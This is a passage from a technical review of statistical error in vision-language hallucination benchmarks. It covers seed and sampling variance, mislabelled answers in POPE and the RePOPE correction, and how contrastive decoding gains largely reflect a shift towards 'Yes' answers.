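The coin-toss limit shows how much of this could carry over to hallucination benchmarks.

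| Test | Items | Largest standard deviation from token sampling |
|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 30 | 9.1 points |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 | 5.1 points |
| CHAIR-S | 500 | 2.2 points |
| POPE, one version | 3,000 | 0.9 points |

The real figures should be lower, because a model gives many of its answers with a probability close to 1. But on POPE, even a variation of less than 0.9 points matters when the claimed gain is one point. LLaVA-1.5's results in *ONLY* differ by 19 answers, or about 0.6 points of accuracy, which sampling may have caused.

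### Retraining the same model

Few papers measure how much scores on hallucination benchmarks change with retraining. *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (SR, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for POPE. It covers 14 benchmarks, but not CHAIR or AMBER. SR trained LLaVA-1.5 from the start of its visual training, but repeated only the second training stage for InternVL2.5, whose first-stage data isn't fully public. SR ran each configuration five times with different seeds and five times with the same seed. The table gives the standard deviation of F1 on the random, popular and adversarial versions of POPE, in that order.

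| Model | Different seeds | Same seed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.27 / 0.20 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.29 / 0.29 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.27 / 0.25 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.47 / 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.24 / 0.16 / 0.28 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.23 / 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.44 / 0.36 / 0.32 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.15 / 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.55 / 0.48 |

Fixing the seed didn't make training repeatable, because the training software was not deterministic. Same-seed runs sometimes varied more than different-seed runs, which is odd because this nondeterminism affects both. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

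A typical standard deviation in the table is about 0.3 points. The difference between two training runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.3, or 0.42 points, so retraining alone could easily produce a gain of up to 0.8 points. SR notes that papers often credit gains of 0.5 to 1 point to changes in model architecture.

The spread was much larger on some small benchmarks. It reached 3.1 points on MM-Vet, which has 217 questions, and 4.2 points on a set of 76 questions about object positions. On VQAv2, a very large test, it was at most 0.14.

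Differences in setup can affect scores more than the seed does. LLaVA-1.5's average F1 on the random version of POPE was 87.1 in the runs with different seeds and 84.6 in the runs with one seed. That gap is nearly ten times the standard deviation among seeds, so the two groups of runs probably differed in something besides the seed.

SR tested ways to reduce the variation. Larger models did not consistently vary less, and longer fine-tuning helped mainly on benchmarks whose data resembled the training data. The most promising change was cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of reading the answer it generates. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, the standard deviations fell from 0.57, 0.90 and 0.49 to 0.30, 0.18 and 0.37 with cloze scoring. But ordinary scoring of the same model produced almost the same low figures in the table above, so the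 apparent improvement may reflect an unusually variable comparison group. Cloze scoring also increased the spread on two other benchmarks.

A significance test on the answers of two trained models doesn't account for variation between training runs. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (Jerge, Pelczar and Downes, 2026) proposes a form of reinforcement learning that adds noise to a model's internal state while it generates practice answers. A model trained this way scored 87.0% on POPE, compared with 86.5% for a rival method that adds noise to images, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.007. This is good evidence that the two trained models differ, but much weaker evidence that the methods do, because each was trained only once for this comparison. If SR's typical spread applied here, two runs of the same method would differ by at least half a percentage point about a quarter of the time.

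Jerge and colleagues acknowledge this. They trained three configurations with a second seed, and the gain on reasoning tests had the same sign with both seeds. The POPE and HallusionBench results come from a single seed.

### How the sources of variation combine

Suppose researchers train a method R times, run each trained model K times, and use the same n questions throughout. If the questions are independent, the variance of the average score is

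Var = B/n + W/(nRK) + T/R.

B measures how much the chance of a correct answer differs from question to question. W is the variance from token sampling on a typical question. T is the variance between trained models' scores on these questions with decoding noise averaged out.

More questions reduce the first two terms, more decoding runs reduce only the second, and more training runs reduce the second and third. When T is zero, B + W equals p(1 − p), so the usual standard error of a score already includes the randomness of one decoding run. It does not include variation from retraining. Greedy decoding reduces W to almost zero, but the usual standard error stays about the same because each question is now simply right or wrong, which increases B.

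The formula helps reconcile two 2026 findings that seem to conflict. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, a benchmark built mainly on footage from fixed cameras, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) concluded that the choice of test items is the dominant source of error. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times on five tasks with greedy decoding. The last column below comes from their 95% intervals.

| Task | Standard deviation across runs | Standard error from test items |
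|---|---|---|
| Event verification | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| Video question answering | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| Pointing to objects | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Video captioning | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Object tracking | 0.40 | 1.5 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, reached the opposite conclusion after fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They estimated the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and judged training variation to be roughly twice as large. Every effect they had measured from a single run of a recipe was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds.

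Bhat and colleagues reran a fixed model with greedy decoding, so their measurement included no variation between training runs and very little between decoding runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also decoded greedily, but they retrained the model each time, so nearly all of their spread came from training. Bhat and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide for a decoding method applied to a fixed model, while a fine-tuning method needs a separate estimate of the variation between training runs.

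The size of T in the Greek experiment may not be typical. It is a standard deviation estimated from only three runs, and its 95% interval is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The scores also look more like the result of an occasional failed run than like draws from a normal distribution. In the low-scoring run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

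On POPE, SR's typical spread between training runs is 0.3 points, about half the standard error of a single score. This spread matters more in a paired comparison, which cancels much of the error from the choice of questions but none of the variation from training. In the earlier POPE example, the paired standard error was 0.45 points, and training each method once would add an error of about 0.42 points.

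### A worked example with three training seeds

Suppose a fine-tuning method scores 86.2%, 87.0% and 87.8% on POPE with three training seeds. The mean is 87.0% and the standard deviation is 0.8 points, so the standard error of the mean is 0.8/√3, or 0.46. Because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30, from Student's t-distribution, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is ±2.0 points, or 85.0% to 89.0%. With the same standard deviation, five seeds would give ±1.0 and ten would give ±0.6.

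If a baseline has the same spread over three seeds and a mean of 86.0%, the gain is 1.0 point with an interval of ±1.8. This interval is slightly narrower than the one for a single mean because six runs estimate the standard deviation better than three. It covers only retraining on these particular questions. Adding the question error of 0.45 points gives the following standard errors for the gain:

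| Training runs per method | From retraining | From questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The combined figures are slightly too high because some answers differ between two trained models only because of training noise, which the sum counts twice. Even without the question error, detecting a true one-point gain 80% of the time would take about ten training runs per method. With that many runs, the questions contribute more error than retraining does, and adding photographs becomes a better way to reduce the total error than adding runs.

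## Wrong labels and scores near the ceiling on POPE

More photographs and more training runs reduce random error, but neither corrects mistakes in the answer key. POPE takes its key from COCO's annotations, so it repeats their errors. In some photographs the annotators overlooked a person behind glass, so the official answer to "Is there a person in the image?" is "No", and a correct "Yes" counts as a false positive. In another photograph they labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, so a model loses a point for correctly answering "No" to the motorcycle question and gains one for repeating the annotators' mistake.

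### How many labels are wrong

Neuhaus and Hein measured how common such mistakes are. Two people reviewed all 500 photographs and agreed on "Yes", "No" or "ambiguous" for every question. The corrected benchmark, RePOPE, reverses the labels they found wrong and omits the ambiguous questions.

| POPE's answer | Label right | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same questions in all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
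| "No", random version | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular version | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial version | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all versions | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "Yes" labels come from look-alikes, such as parsley marked as broccoli or a kite carried over the shoulder marked as an umbrella. Wrong "No" labels usually involve objects that are barely visible, like the chairs behind a tennis player or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous questions depend on definitions, and COCO is inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. "No" labels are less reliable in the adversarial version because it asks about objects that often appear with those already labeled in the image, so an object marked absent is more likely to be present.

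"Yes" labels in POPE are wrong more often than "No" labels. Judging by the number of questions left in RePOPE, 139 of the 1,500 "Yes" labels are wrong, compared with 33 of the adversarial "No" labels and five of the random ones. These errors favor models that say "Yes" more often, whereas errors split evenly between the two answers would mostly blur the differences between models. If a new method leads a model to say "Yes" to 30 more of the 139 absent objects, its accuracy on POPE rises by one percentage point, although all 30 new answers are hallucinations. This is one reason to be suspicious of decoding methods that raise the yes-rate.

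In COCO as a whole, missing labels are more common than wrong ones. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated the 5,000 images in its 2017 validation set, with at least 11 people judging each object. They found 40% more objects, mostly small ones that the original annotators had missed. Experts who checked a sample of the original labels found the wrong class on only 3.9% (± 2.5 points).

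The two studies are compatible because POPE asks only whether a type of object is present. If annotators miss one person in a crowd but mark another, the answer doesn't change. A photograph with twelve people and one doubtful handbag can produce one question about people and one about the handbag, so doubtful objects probably carry more weight in POPE than in COCO.

### How the ranking changes

Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 open-weight models with both sets of labels. The counts below are averages over the three versions, and F1 is the average of the three F1 scores.

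| | InternVL2.5-26B | Ovis2-4B | InternVL2.5-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,402 → 1,168 | 1,294 → 1,124 | 1,246 → 1,101 |
| False positives | 217 → 215 | 86 → 84 | 64 → 60 |
| Missed objects | 98 → 12 | 206 → 56 | 254 → 78 |
| Yes-rate | 54.0% → 50.7% | 46.0% → 44.3% | 43.7% → 42.6% |
| F1 | 90.1% → 91.3% | 89.9% → 94.2% | 88.7% → 94.1% |
| Rank | 1st → 10th | 3rd → 1st | 12th → 2nd |

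InternVL2.5-26B and InternVL2.5-78B made almost the same number of errors under the original labels, 315 and 318 per version, but 227 and 138 under the corrected labels. Nearly all of the difference comes from the "Yes" questions. The larger model had said "No" to many objects that were absent or doubtful, so relabeling removed 176 of its 254 supposed misses. The smaller model had said "Yes" to most of those objects. It had only 98 misses to begin with, so relabeling could correct fewer of them, and it also removed 234 of the model's true positives because the objects were absent or doubtful.

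The five models that answered "Yes" to more than 52% of POPE's questions ranked 1st, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th on the original labels and 10th, 12th, 15th, 16th and 17th on the corrected ones. But a low yes-rate doesn't guarantee a high rank. PaliGemma-3B had the lowest yes-rate of all and rose only from 17th to 14th, because it still missed many real objects.

Relabeling also reverses the order of PaliGemma2-10B and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral on the adversarial version. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral had the higher F1 on the original labels, but on the corrected labels it scores 88.6% and PaliGemma2-10B scores 91.0%.

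The original ranking was already unreliable, because the top eight models lay within 0.8 points of each other, which is within the sampling error of a single POPE score. The new top three are within 0.1 points of each other, so Ovis2-4B's first place means little. The gap of about three points between these three and InternVL2.5-26B is much more informative.

Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels left the ranking of six object detectors largely unchanged. The detectors' scores were much further apart than those of models on POPE, with average precision on COCO ranging from 28.7 to 56.9. Two pairs of detectors with adjacent ranks swapped places, and one of those pairs had been 0.7 points apart. Wrong labels are most likely to reorder models when the scores are close and the errors favor one kind of answer, and both are true of POPE.

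### False positives on the random version

The average number of false positives barely changes with relabeling, but this hides opposite changes in the different versions.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 60 → 111 | 229 → 216 | 361 → 317 |
| Ovis2-8B | 22 → 45 | 74 → 73 | 132 → 114 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 33 | 68 → 62 | 112 → 85 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 11 → 34 | 49 → 54 | 78 → 71 |

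Relabeling raises this count by turning 139 "Yes" questions into "No" questions, which exposes hallucinations that POPE had recorded as correct answers. It also lowers the count by removing or reversing some of the old "No" questions, on which POPE had wrongly counted answers as hallucinations. On the random version, only 24 old "No" questions are removed or reversed, so the count roughly doubles for most models. POPE had therefore missed about half of the real hallucinations on this version. On the adversarial version, 142 old "No" questions are removed or reversed, and the count falls slightly.

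Neuhaus and Hein suggest that the "No" questions of the random version are saturated, meaning that strong models make too few errors on them to be told apart. Ovis2-8B has 22 recorded false positives there. Eliminating them all without adding any misses would raise accuracy by 0.7 points, so a one-point gain for this model on the random version can't come from fewer recorded false positives alone.

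Even LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older model that many papers still use to test their methods, leaves little room for improvement. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran a compressed copy of it and counted 43 false positives and 309 misses on the random version, so removing all its hallucinations would add 1.4 points. On the adversarial version it had 182 false positives, so removing those could add up to six points. A decoding correction in *BTS* (2026) cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's false positives from 141 to 125 on 2,400 adversarial questions, a statistically significant improvement, but had no significant effect on the random version. The number of misses, about 250 per version, hardly changed. Misses occur on the "Yes" questions, which have the worst labels, so some misses are probably correct answers.

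The false positives that POPE records are often wrong too. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) examined 137 cases in which PaliGemma-3B said "Yes" and POPE's answer was "No". The object was present in 25.5% of them, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. The remaining 71 cases, about half, were clear hallucinations.

This fits with the RePOPE counts. PaliGemma-3B has 138 false positives across the three versions on the original labels and 159 on the corrected ones. If about 71 of the original cases survive, the other 88 must come from "Yes" questions with wrong labels. Each of those questions appears in all three versions, so the 88 cases are about 29 separate hallucinations that were originally scored as correct. The total rose by only 15%, but more than half of the false positives on the corrected labels are new.

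### Scores of 2026 models

Wrong labels also put a ceiling on POPE scores. On the adversarial version, a viewer who agreed with RePOPE's annotators on every clear question would still be marked wrong on 172 questions because of wrong labels. If the viewer also matched COCO's labels on half of the 316 ambiguous questions, accuracy would be 89.0%. The same calculation gives 89.5% on the popular version and 91.4% on the random one.

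Small models now score about as high as this. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, which has two billion parameters, both alone and as part of the paper's own system. In that system, the small model answers first and zooms in on part of the image, and a larger model helps with the uncertain cases.

| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined viewer, original labels | 91.4% | 89.5% | 89.0% |
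| Qwen3-VL-2B, original labels | 92.1% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| SpecLook with DeepEyes-7B, original labels | 93.1% | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| SpecLook with DeepEyes-7B, corrected labels | 96.8% | 94.7% | 93.7% |

A model can score higher than the imagined viewer by matching COCO's labels more often on the doubtful questions, so further gains at this level are hard to interpret. On the corrected labels, SpecLook still makes about 90 errors on the random version and 170 on the adversarial one. That leaves some room for improvement, but halving the errors on the random version would add only 1.6 points.

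Other results from 2026 are in the same range:

- *PVFH-Bench* (2026) lists POPE accuracies of 88.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 89.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B, taken from *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?* (2026). Four times as many parameters make a difference of 0.3 points.
- *To See or To Please* (2026) reports accuracies of 79.5% to 88.5% for nine models, with the top six within three points of F1. It uses only 600 questions, so the sampling error is nearly as large as that spread.
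- *SAVAA* (2026) averages over COCO and two other image collections. Unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B scores 93.2% on the random version, and none of the four mitigation methods in the comparison, including SAVAA itself, improves on that.

Regrading old answers with the corrected labels requires no new model runs, and it can support a claim as well as undermine one. Ding and Zhang did this for SpecLook and an earlier system, SpecEyes. SpecLook's lead on the adversarial version grew from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the larger model. They also examined 234 answers that the small model had given confidently without zooming in and that the original labels marked wrong. RePOPE reverses the label for 137 of these and drops 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 errors. These counts pool the three versions, so the same "Yes" question can count up to three times.

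### Harder questions about absent objects

Correcting POPE's labels doesn't make its questions harder, so Augustin and colleagues built a new test, DASH-B, from photographs known to cause wrong answers. For each of 380 types of object, they used a language model to describe scenes that might cause a false "Yes", and an image generator to produce pictures that did. They then searched a collection of web images for similar real photographs and kept those where a vision-language model answered "Yes" but an object detector didn't find the object. In a sample of these photographs, 5.2% did contain the object, compared with 25.5% of PaliGemma's supposed hallucinations on POPE.

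DASH-B uses only photographs that also fooled two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B. Two people checked the photographs for 70 types of object, leaving 1,341 that did not contain the object. Augustin and colleagues added an equal number that do. The table shows how often each model correctly answers "No" when asked about an absent object.

| Model | Rank on RePOPE | Correct "No" on POPE | Correct "No" on DASH-B |
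|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 1 | 94.3% | 31.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 2 | 95.7% | 50.3% |
| Ovis2-8B | 3 | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 4 | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 5 | 95.8% | 60.2% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 10 | 85.6% | 57.3% |

DASH-B ranks the models quite differently from RePOPE. InternVL2.5-26B, which fell from first place to tenth after relabeling, hallucinates less often on DASH-B's photographs than the three models at the top of the corrected ranking. RePOPE measures more accurately than POPE how models handle 80 common objects in COCO photographs, but a high score on it is a poor guide to how a model handles unusual scenes. DASH-B has its own bias because it consists of photographs that fooled particular models, so its rates describe hard cases and do not estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use.

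Progress on DASH-B may not show up on POPE. When Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on photographs of this kind, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B but fell from 87.2% to 86.4% on POPE. Training on similar images should raise the DASH-B score, but accuracy also rose by 2.2 points on AMBER's questions about whether objects exist. Someone who looked only at POPE would have concluded that the training made the model slightly worse.

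Questions about COCO photographs can also still be hard. PVFH-Bench uses 258 of these photographs and asks about an absent object that resembles a present one, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper. When asked whether the look-alike is there, Qwen3-VL-8B is right 80.6% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 74.0%. When the question assumes the object is there, as in "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?", both models' accuracy falls to 58.1%. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the ten models tested without step-by-step reasoning, is right about 72% of the time on such questions. A human check found 113 of 114 absent-object labels correct, so wrong labels explain very few of these errors.

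*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) introduces another successor, POPEv2, which uses altered images. It reports the share of correct "No" answers separately, as well as how far the yes-rate is from 50%, which makes a shift towards "Yes" easy to spot.

### Limits of relabeling

RePOPE is no longer balanced. Its random version has 1,159 questions with the answer "Yes" and 1,615 with the answer "No", so a model that always answers "No" gets 58% accuracy. Neuhaus and Hein warn that accuracy may therefore be biased. Averaging the accuracy on the two kinds of question corrects for this and, using the mean counts, gives 92.6% for InternVL2.5-26B, 94.7% for InternVL2.5-78B and 94.9% for Ovis2-4B. The gap between the two InternVL models narrows from 3.3 points to 2.2, but the order is the same, so the imbalance does not explain the change in ranking.

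Leaving out ambiguous questions removes between 226 and 316 questions per version. This makes the test slightly smaller and probably easier, which pushes scores closer to the ceiling. Penquitt and colleagues instead keep doubtful objects and record how the annotators' votes split. If seven of eleven people call something a bicycle, a scoring rule can reward a model for giving that label a similar probability. POPE could use such labels too, but it would have to score probabilities instead of one-word answers.

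RePOPE also had only two annotators. Neuhaus and Hein publish the labels the two agreed on, but not how often they first disagreed. People who see a suggested label tend to accept it. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators who saw a suggested label for COCO's kitchen objects chose it 16.8 percentage points more often than annotators who saw none. Anyone checking the answer to "Is there a laptop?" has also seen a suggested label, so RePOPE may still contain some wrong "Yes" labels.

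Other researchers have started to use the corrected labels, but the correction covers only the COCO part of the extended benchmark. *Mask What Matters* (2026), which proposes a form of contrastive decoding, uses RePOPE for its COCO questions and the original labels for the other two thirds of the test.

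## Contrastive decoding and the tendency to answer Yes

POPE's wrong labels favor models that answer "Yes" more often, and contrastive decoding often makes models do this. The technique became popular because it needs no retraining and its gains on POPE looked large. Those gains are now the best-studied example of improvements that largely disappeared when other researchers changed the baseline.

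### How VCD, ICD and SID work

In contrastive decoding, the degraded run is meant to cause more hallucinations than the normal one. At each step, both runs give every possible next token a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. The method then moves the normal logits away from the degraded ones:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × normal logit − α × degraded logit

The strength α is usually 1, which makes a token's adjusted probability proportional to p²/q, where p is its probability in the normal run and q is its probability in the degraded run.

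Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced VCD, which degrades the image with random noise. One of their examples is a photograph of a black banana. As they add noise, the model assigns more probability to "yellow" and "green", the usual colors of bananas. If, for example, the model gives "black" 45% and "yellow" 55% with the clear image, and 10% and 90% with the noisy one, then p²/q is 2.03 for "black" and 0.34 for "yellow", so the adjusted probability of "black" is 86%. The subtraction has removed much of the influence of the usual color of bananas.

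Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) degrades the instruction and leaves the image unchanged. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a sentence such as "You are a confused object detector" before the instruction. They designed ICD for models like InstructBLIP, in which the instruction helps select the image features that reach the language model.

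*Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SID, which leaves both the image and the text prompt unchanged. The model represents an image as a sequence of several hundred tokens. After the first few layers, SID's degraded run keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, the remaining tokens mostly represent the background.

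Subtraction can also promote absurd tokens. In the banana example, a token with a normal probability of 0.1% and a degraded probability of 0.0001% would have a p²/q of 1, higher than that of "yellow". All three methods therefore add an adaptive plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose normal probability is less than β times that of the most probable token, where β is usually 0.1. This constraint matters a great deal, although it has nothing to do with images or hallucination.

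### The original claim

Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the random version of POPE from 83.3% to 87.7%, averaged over five runs. That is far too large to be sampling error. Their precision and recall figures are enough to work out how many errors of each kind the model made per 3,000 questions:

| POPE version | Accuracy | False "Yes" | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
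| Random | 83.3% → 87.7% | 93 → 117 | 408 → 251 |
| Popular | 81.9% → 85.4% | 136 → 188 | 408 → 251 |
| Adversarial | 79.0% → 80.9% | 223 → 323 | 409 → 251 |

Accuracy and the number of hallucinations both rose on all three versions. On the adversarial version, VCD added about 100 false "Yes" answers, and the accuracy gain came entirely from objects the model had previously missed. Leng and colleagues noted that the improvement came mainly from recall and interpreted this as a better ability to detect objects.

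The baseline is also weak. Both the unmodified model and VCD chose their answers by sampling, which sometimes picks the less likely answer. In the paper's supplement, the unmodified model scores 87.1% on the random version with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding alone therefore provides 3.8 points of the 4.4-point gain. Adding VCD to greedy decoding raises accuracy to 88.5%, but it also raises the number of false "Yes" answers from about 31 to 114.

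### Gains from saying "Yes" more often

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argued that gains like this last one come from a general shift towards "Yes". They ran VCD and SID with greedy decoding and compared them with two deliberately crude alternatives. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. Neither gives the model any new information about the image.

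The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO. The number of false "Yes" answers is 750 + 1,500 × (yes-rate − accuracy), with both rates as fractions. The number of missed objects is almost the same on both versions, so one column covers both.

| | Random: accuracy | Yes-rate | False "Yes" | Adversarial: accuracy | Yes-rate | False "Yes" | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
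| Unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 32 | 83.6% | 42.6% | 135 | 356 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 117 | 81.9% | 53.1% | 318 | 225 |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 68 | 82.3% | 47.9% | 234 | 296 |
| Told to prefer "Yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 39 | 83.7% | 44.0% | 155 | 334 |
| Near-ties forced to "Yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 69 | 83.6% | 50.1% | 248 | 244 |

The unmodified model answers "Yes" too rarely on COCO, only 39.2% of the time when half the objects are present. On the random version, almost any increase in "Yes" answers helps, because it recovers many missed objects and the absent ones are easy to reject. On the adversarial version, the same increase does more harm than good. Averaged over all three versions, VCD scores 85.6% and the unmodified model 85.5%.

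The most informative comparison in the table is between VCD and the rule for near-ties. Both methods recover well over 100 missed objects, but VCD produces 48 more false "Yes" answers than the rule on the random version and 70 more on the adversarial one. If VCD used extra evidence from the image, it should do better than a rule that uses none. The rule may have a small unfair advantage if Yin and colleagues chose its cut-off on the same questions, but its lead over VCD is large.

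The shift lowers accuracy when a model already answers "Yes" too often. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "Yes" to 54.0% of the adversarial questions about GQA images. VCD raises this to 63.3% and lowers accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%, with about 183 more false "Yes" answers. Forcing near-ties to "Yes" lowers accuracy further, to 76.4%. Yin and colleagues also tested VCD and SID with greedy decoding on four other benchmarks, including CHAIR, and both methods worsened the scores on all four.

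The shift occurs because the degraded run mostly answers "No". When Yin and colleagues gave LLaVA only VCD's noisy images, its yes-rate on the random version fell from 39.2% to 28.2%, and its false "Yes" answers fell from about 32 to 23. On these questions, the noise hides objects and the model says they aren't there, so the noise doesn't induce the hallucinations that VCD is supposed to subtract. In another of their examples, a model counted four uncut fruits in a clear photograph, then three, two and none as the noise increased.

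Subtracting a run that leans towards "No" pushes the answer towards "Yes". Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 40% with the clear image and 20% with the noisy one. Then p²/q is 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.45 for "No", and the adjusted probability of "Yes" is 64%. The answer changes from "No" to "Yes" because noise made the object harder to see. This can happen whether or not the object is there.

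The corresponding figures for SID's degraded run contain a mistake. The paper gives a yes-rate of 23.6% and an accuracy of 79.0% on the random version, but a model that answers "Yes" to only 23.6% of the questions on a balanced test cannot exceed 73.6% accuracy. The GQA figures are consistent and support the same explanation. There, SID's degraded run lowers the yes-rate from 54.0% to 43.1%.

### What the plausibility constraint does under sampling

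Most of the early gains came from experiments that used sampling, where the constraint has its own effect. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?" LLaVA-1.5-7B gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. The correct answer is "No", so ordinary sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the constraint discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top token, which here means any token below 9.12%. This removes "Yes", so the model always answers "No".

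More generally, with two possible answers, the constraint removes the less likely one whenever its probability is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. The model then always gives the more likely answer, as it would under greedy decoding, but an answer split 70% to 30% is still chosen at random. To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues sampled from the unmodified model with only the constraint added. The table shows their accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over the random, popular and adversarial versions.

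| | COCO | A-OKVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 82.1% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 83.8% | 81.6% | 80.1% |
| Sampling with VCD | 84.9% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Sampling with ICD | 83.8% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| Sampling with SID | 83.7% | 82.2% | 79.9% |
| Greedy decoding, no contrast | 85.5% | 84.2% | 84.8% |

The constraint alone raises accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, about as much as the three full methods that include it (1.5 to 1.8 points). Plain greedy decoding raises accuracy by 4.6 points, so anyone who wants accurate yes/no answers from this model would do better to use greedy decoding than to sample with any of the three methods.

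Yin and colleagues go further and say that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains, but some of their own results don't support this. On the random version with COCO images, VCD reaches 87.8% and the constraint alone reaches 85.4%, so the constraint achieves less than half of VCD's gain over sampling. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, VCD beats the constraint in all nine combinations of image collection and version, by an average of 0.9 points.

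The shift towards "Yes" explains part of this remainder. In the COCO example, VCD has a yes-rate of 46.4%, against 39.8% for the constraint alone, and about twice as many false "Yes" answers (129 against 66). Another explanation is that the contrast can bring sampling closer to greedy decoding, even where the constraint has no effect. If the degraded run gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability, dividing by q doesn't change their relative probabilities, but squaring p increases the likelier answer's advantage. A split of 70% to 30% becomes 84% to 16%, so sampling picks the less likely answer about half as often. For the 13B model too, greedy decoding without VCD beats sampling with VCD in seven of the nine cases.

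In the original VCD paper, Leng and colleagues varied β, the strength of the constraint, on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about perception and reasoning. With VCD, LLaVA-1.5's perception score was 1,299 without the constraint and 1,474 with β at 0.5, which makes sampling much more like greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues later tested the model without VCD, and it scored 1,282 with sampling and 1,475 with greedy decoding. The two sets of experiments may differ in other ways, but the closeness of both pairs of scores suggests that the contrast was adding very little.

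The evidence on ICD is weaker. For the 7B model, ICD and the constraint alone have identical accuracy, F1 and yes-rate in all six COCO and A-OKVQA comparisons. Two separately sampled runs would almost never match on all of these figures. Either ICD's contrast changed no answers in this implementation, or someone copied the rows by mistake.

### A test inside the model

A crude rule can match a method's score without working in the same way. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism more directly by checking whether the contrast affects hallucinated answers differently from correct ones.

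They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. They passed the intermediate state at each layer through the final output layer, a technique known as the logit lens, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. For both the normal and the degraded run, they calculated a margin, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", which is positive when the model favors "Yes". The difference between the two margins is the shift that contrastive decoding adds to the answer.

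This approach depends on picking the right tokens, because models have several tokens for "Yes" and "No" that differ in capitals and spaces. When Jayakumar and Thilak compared two tokens that LLaVA-1.5-7B never produces at that position, the comparison misclassified 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers on the adversarial version as "Yes". The yes-rate rose to 76% and F1 changed by 6.1 points, more than the adversarial gains in five of the six papers they surveyed. Bendre and colleagues checked for this problem, and their margin matched the model's own answer on at least 8,998 of the 9,000 questions.

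A method that suppresses hallucinations should push the answer towards "No" when the object is absent and leave it alone when the object is present. Bendre and colleagues took the model's "Yes" answers, of which about 260 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. They calculated the AUROC using how far the method pushed each answer away from "Yes" as the suspicion score, so 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

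| | AUC (95% interval) | Average shift, object absent | Average shift, object present | Hallucinations pushed towards "Yes" |
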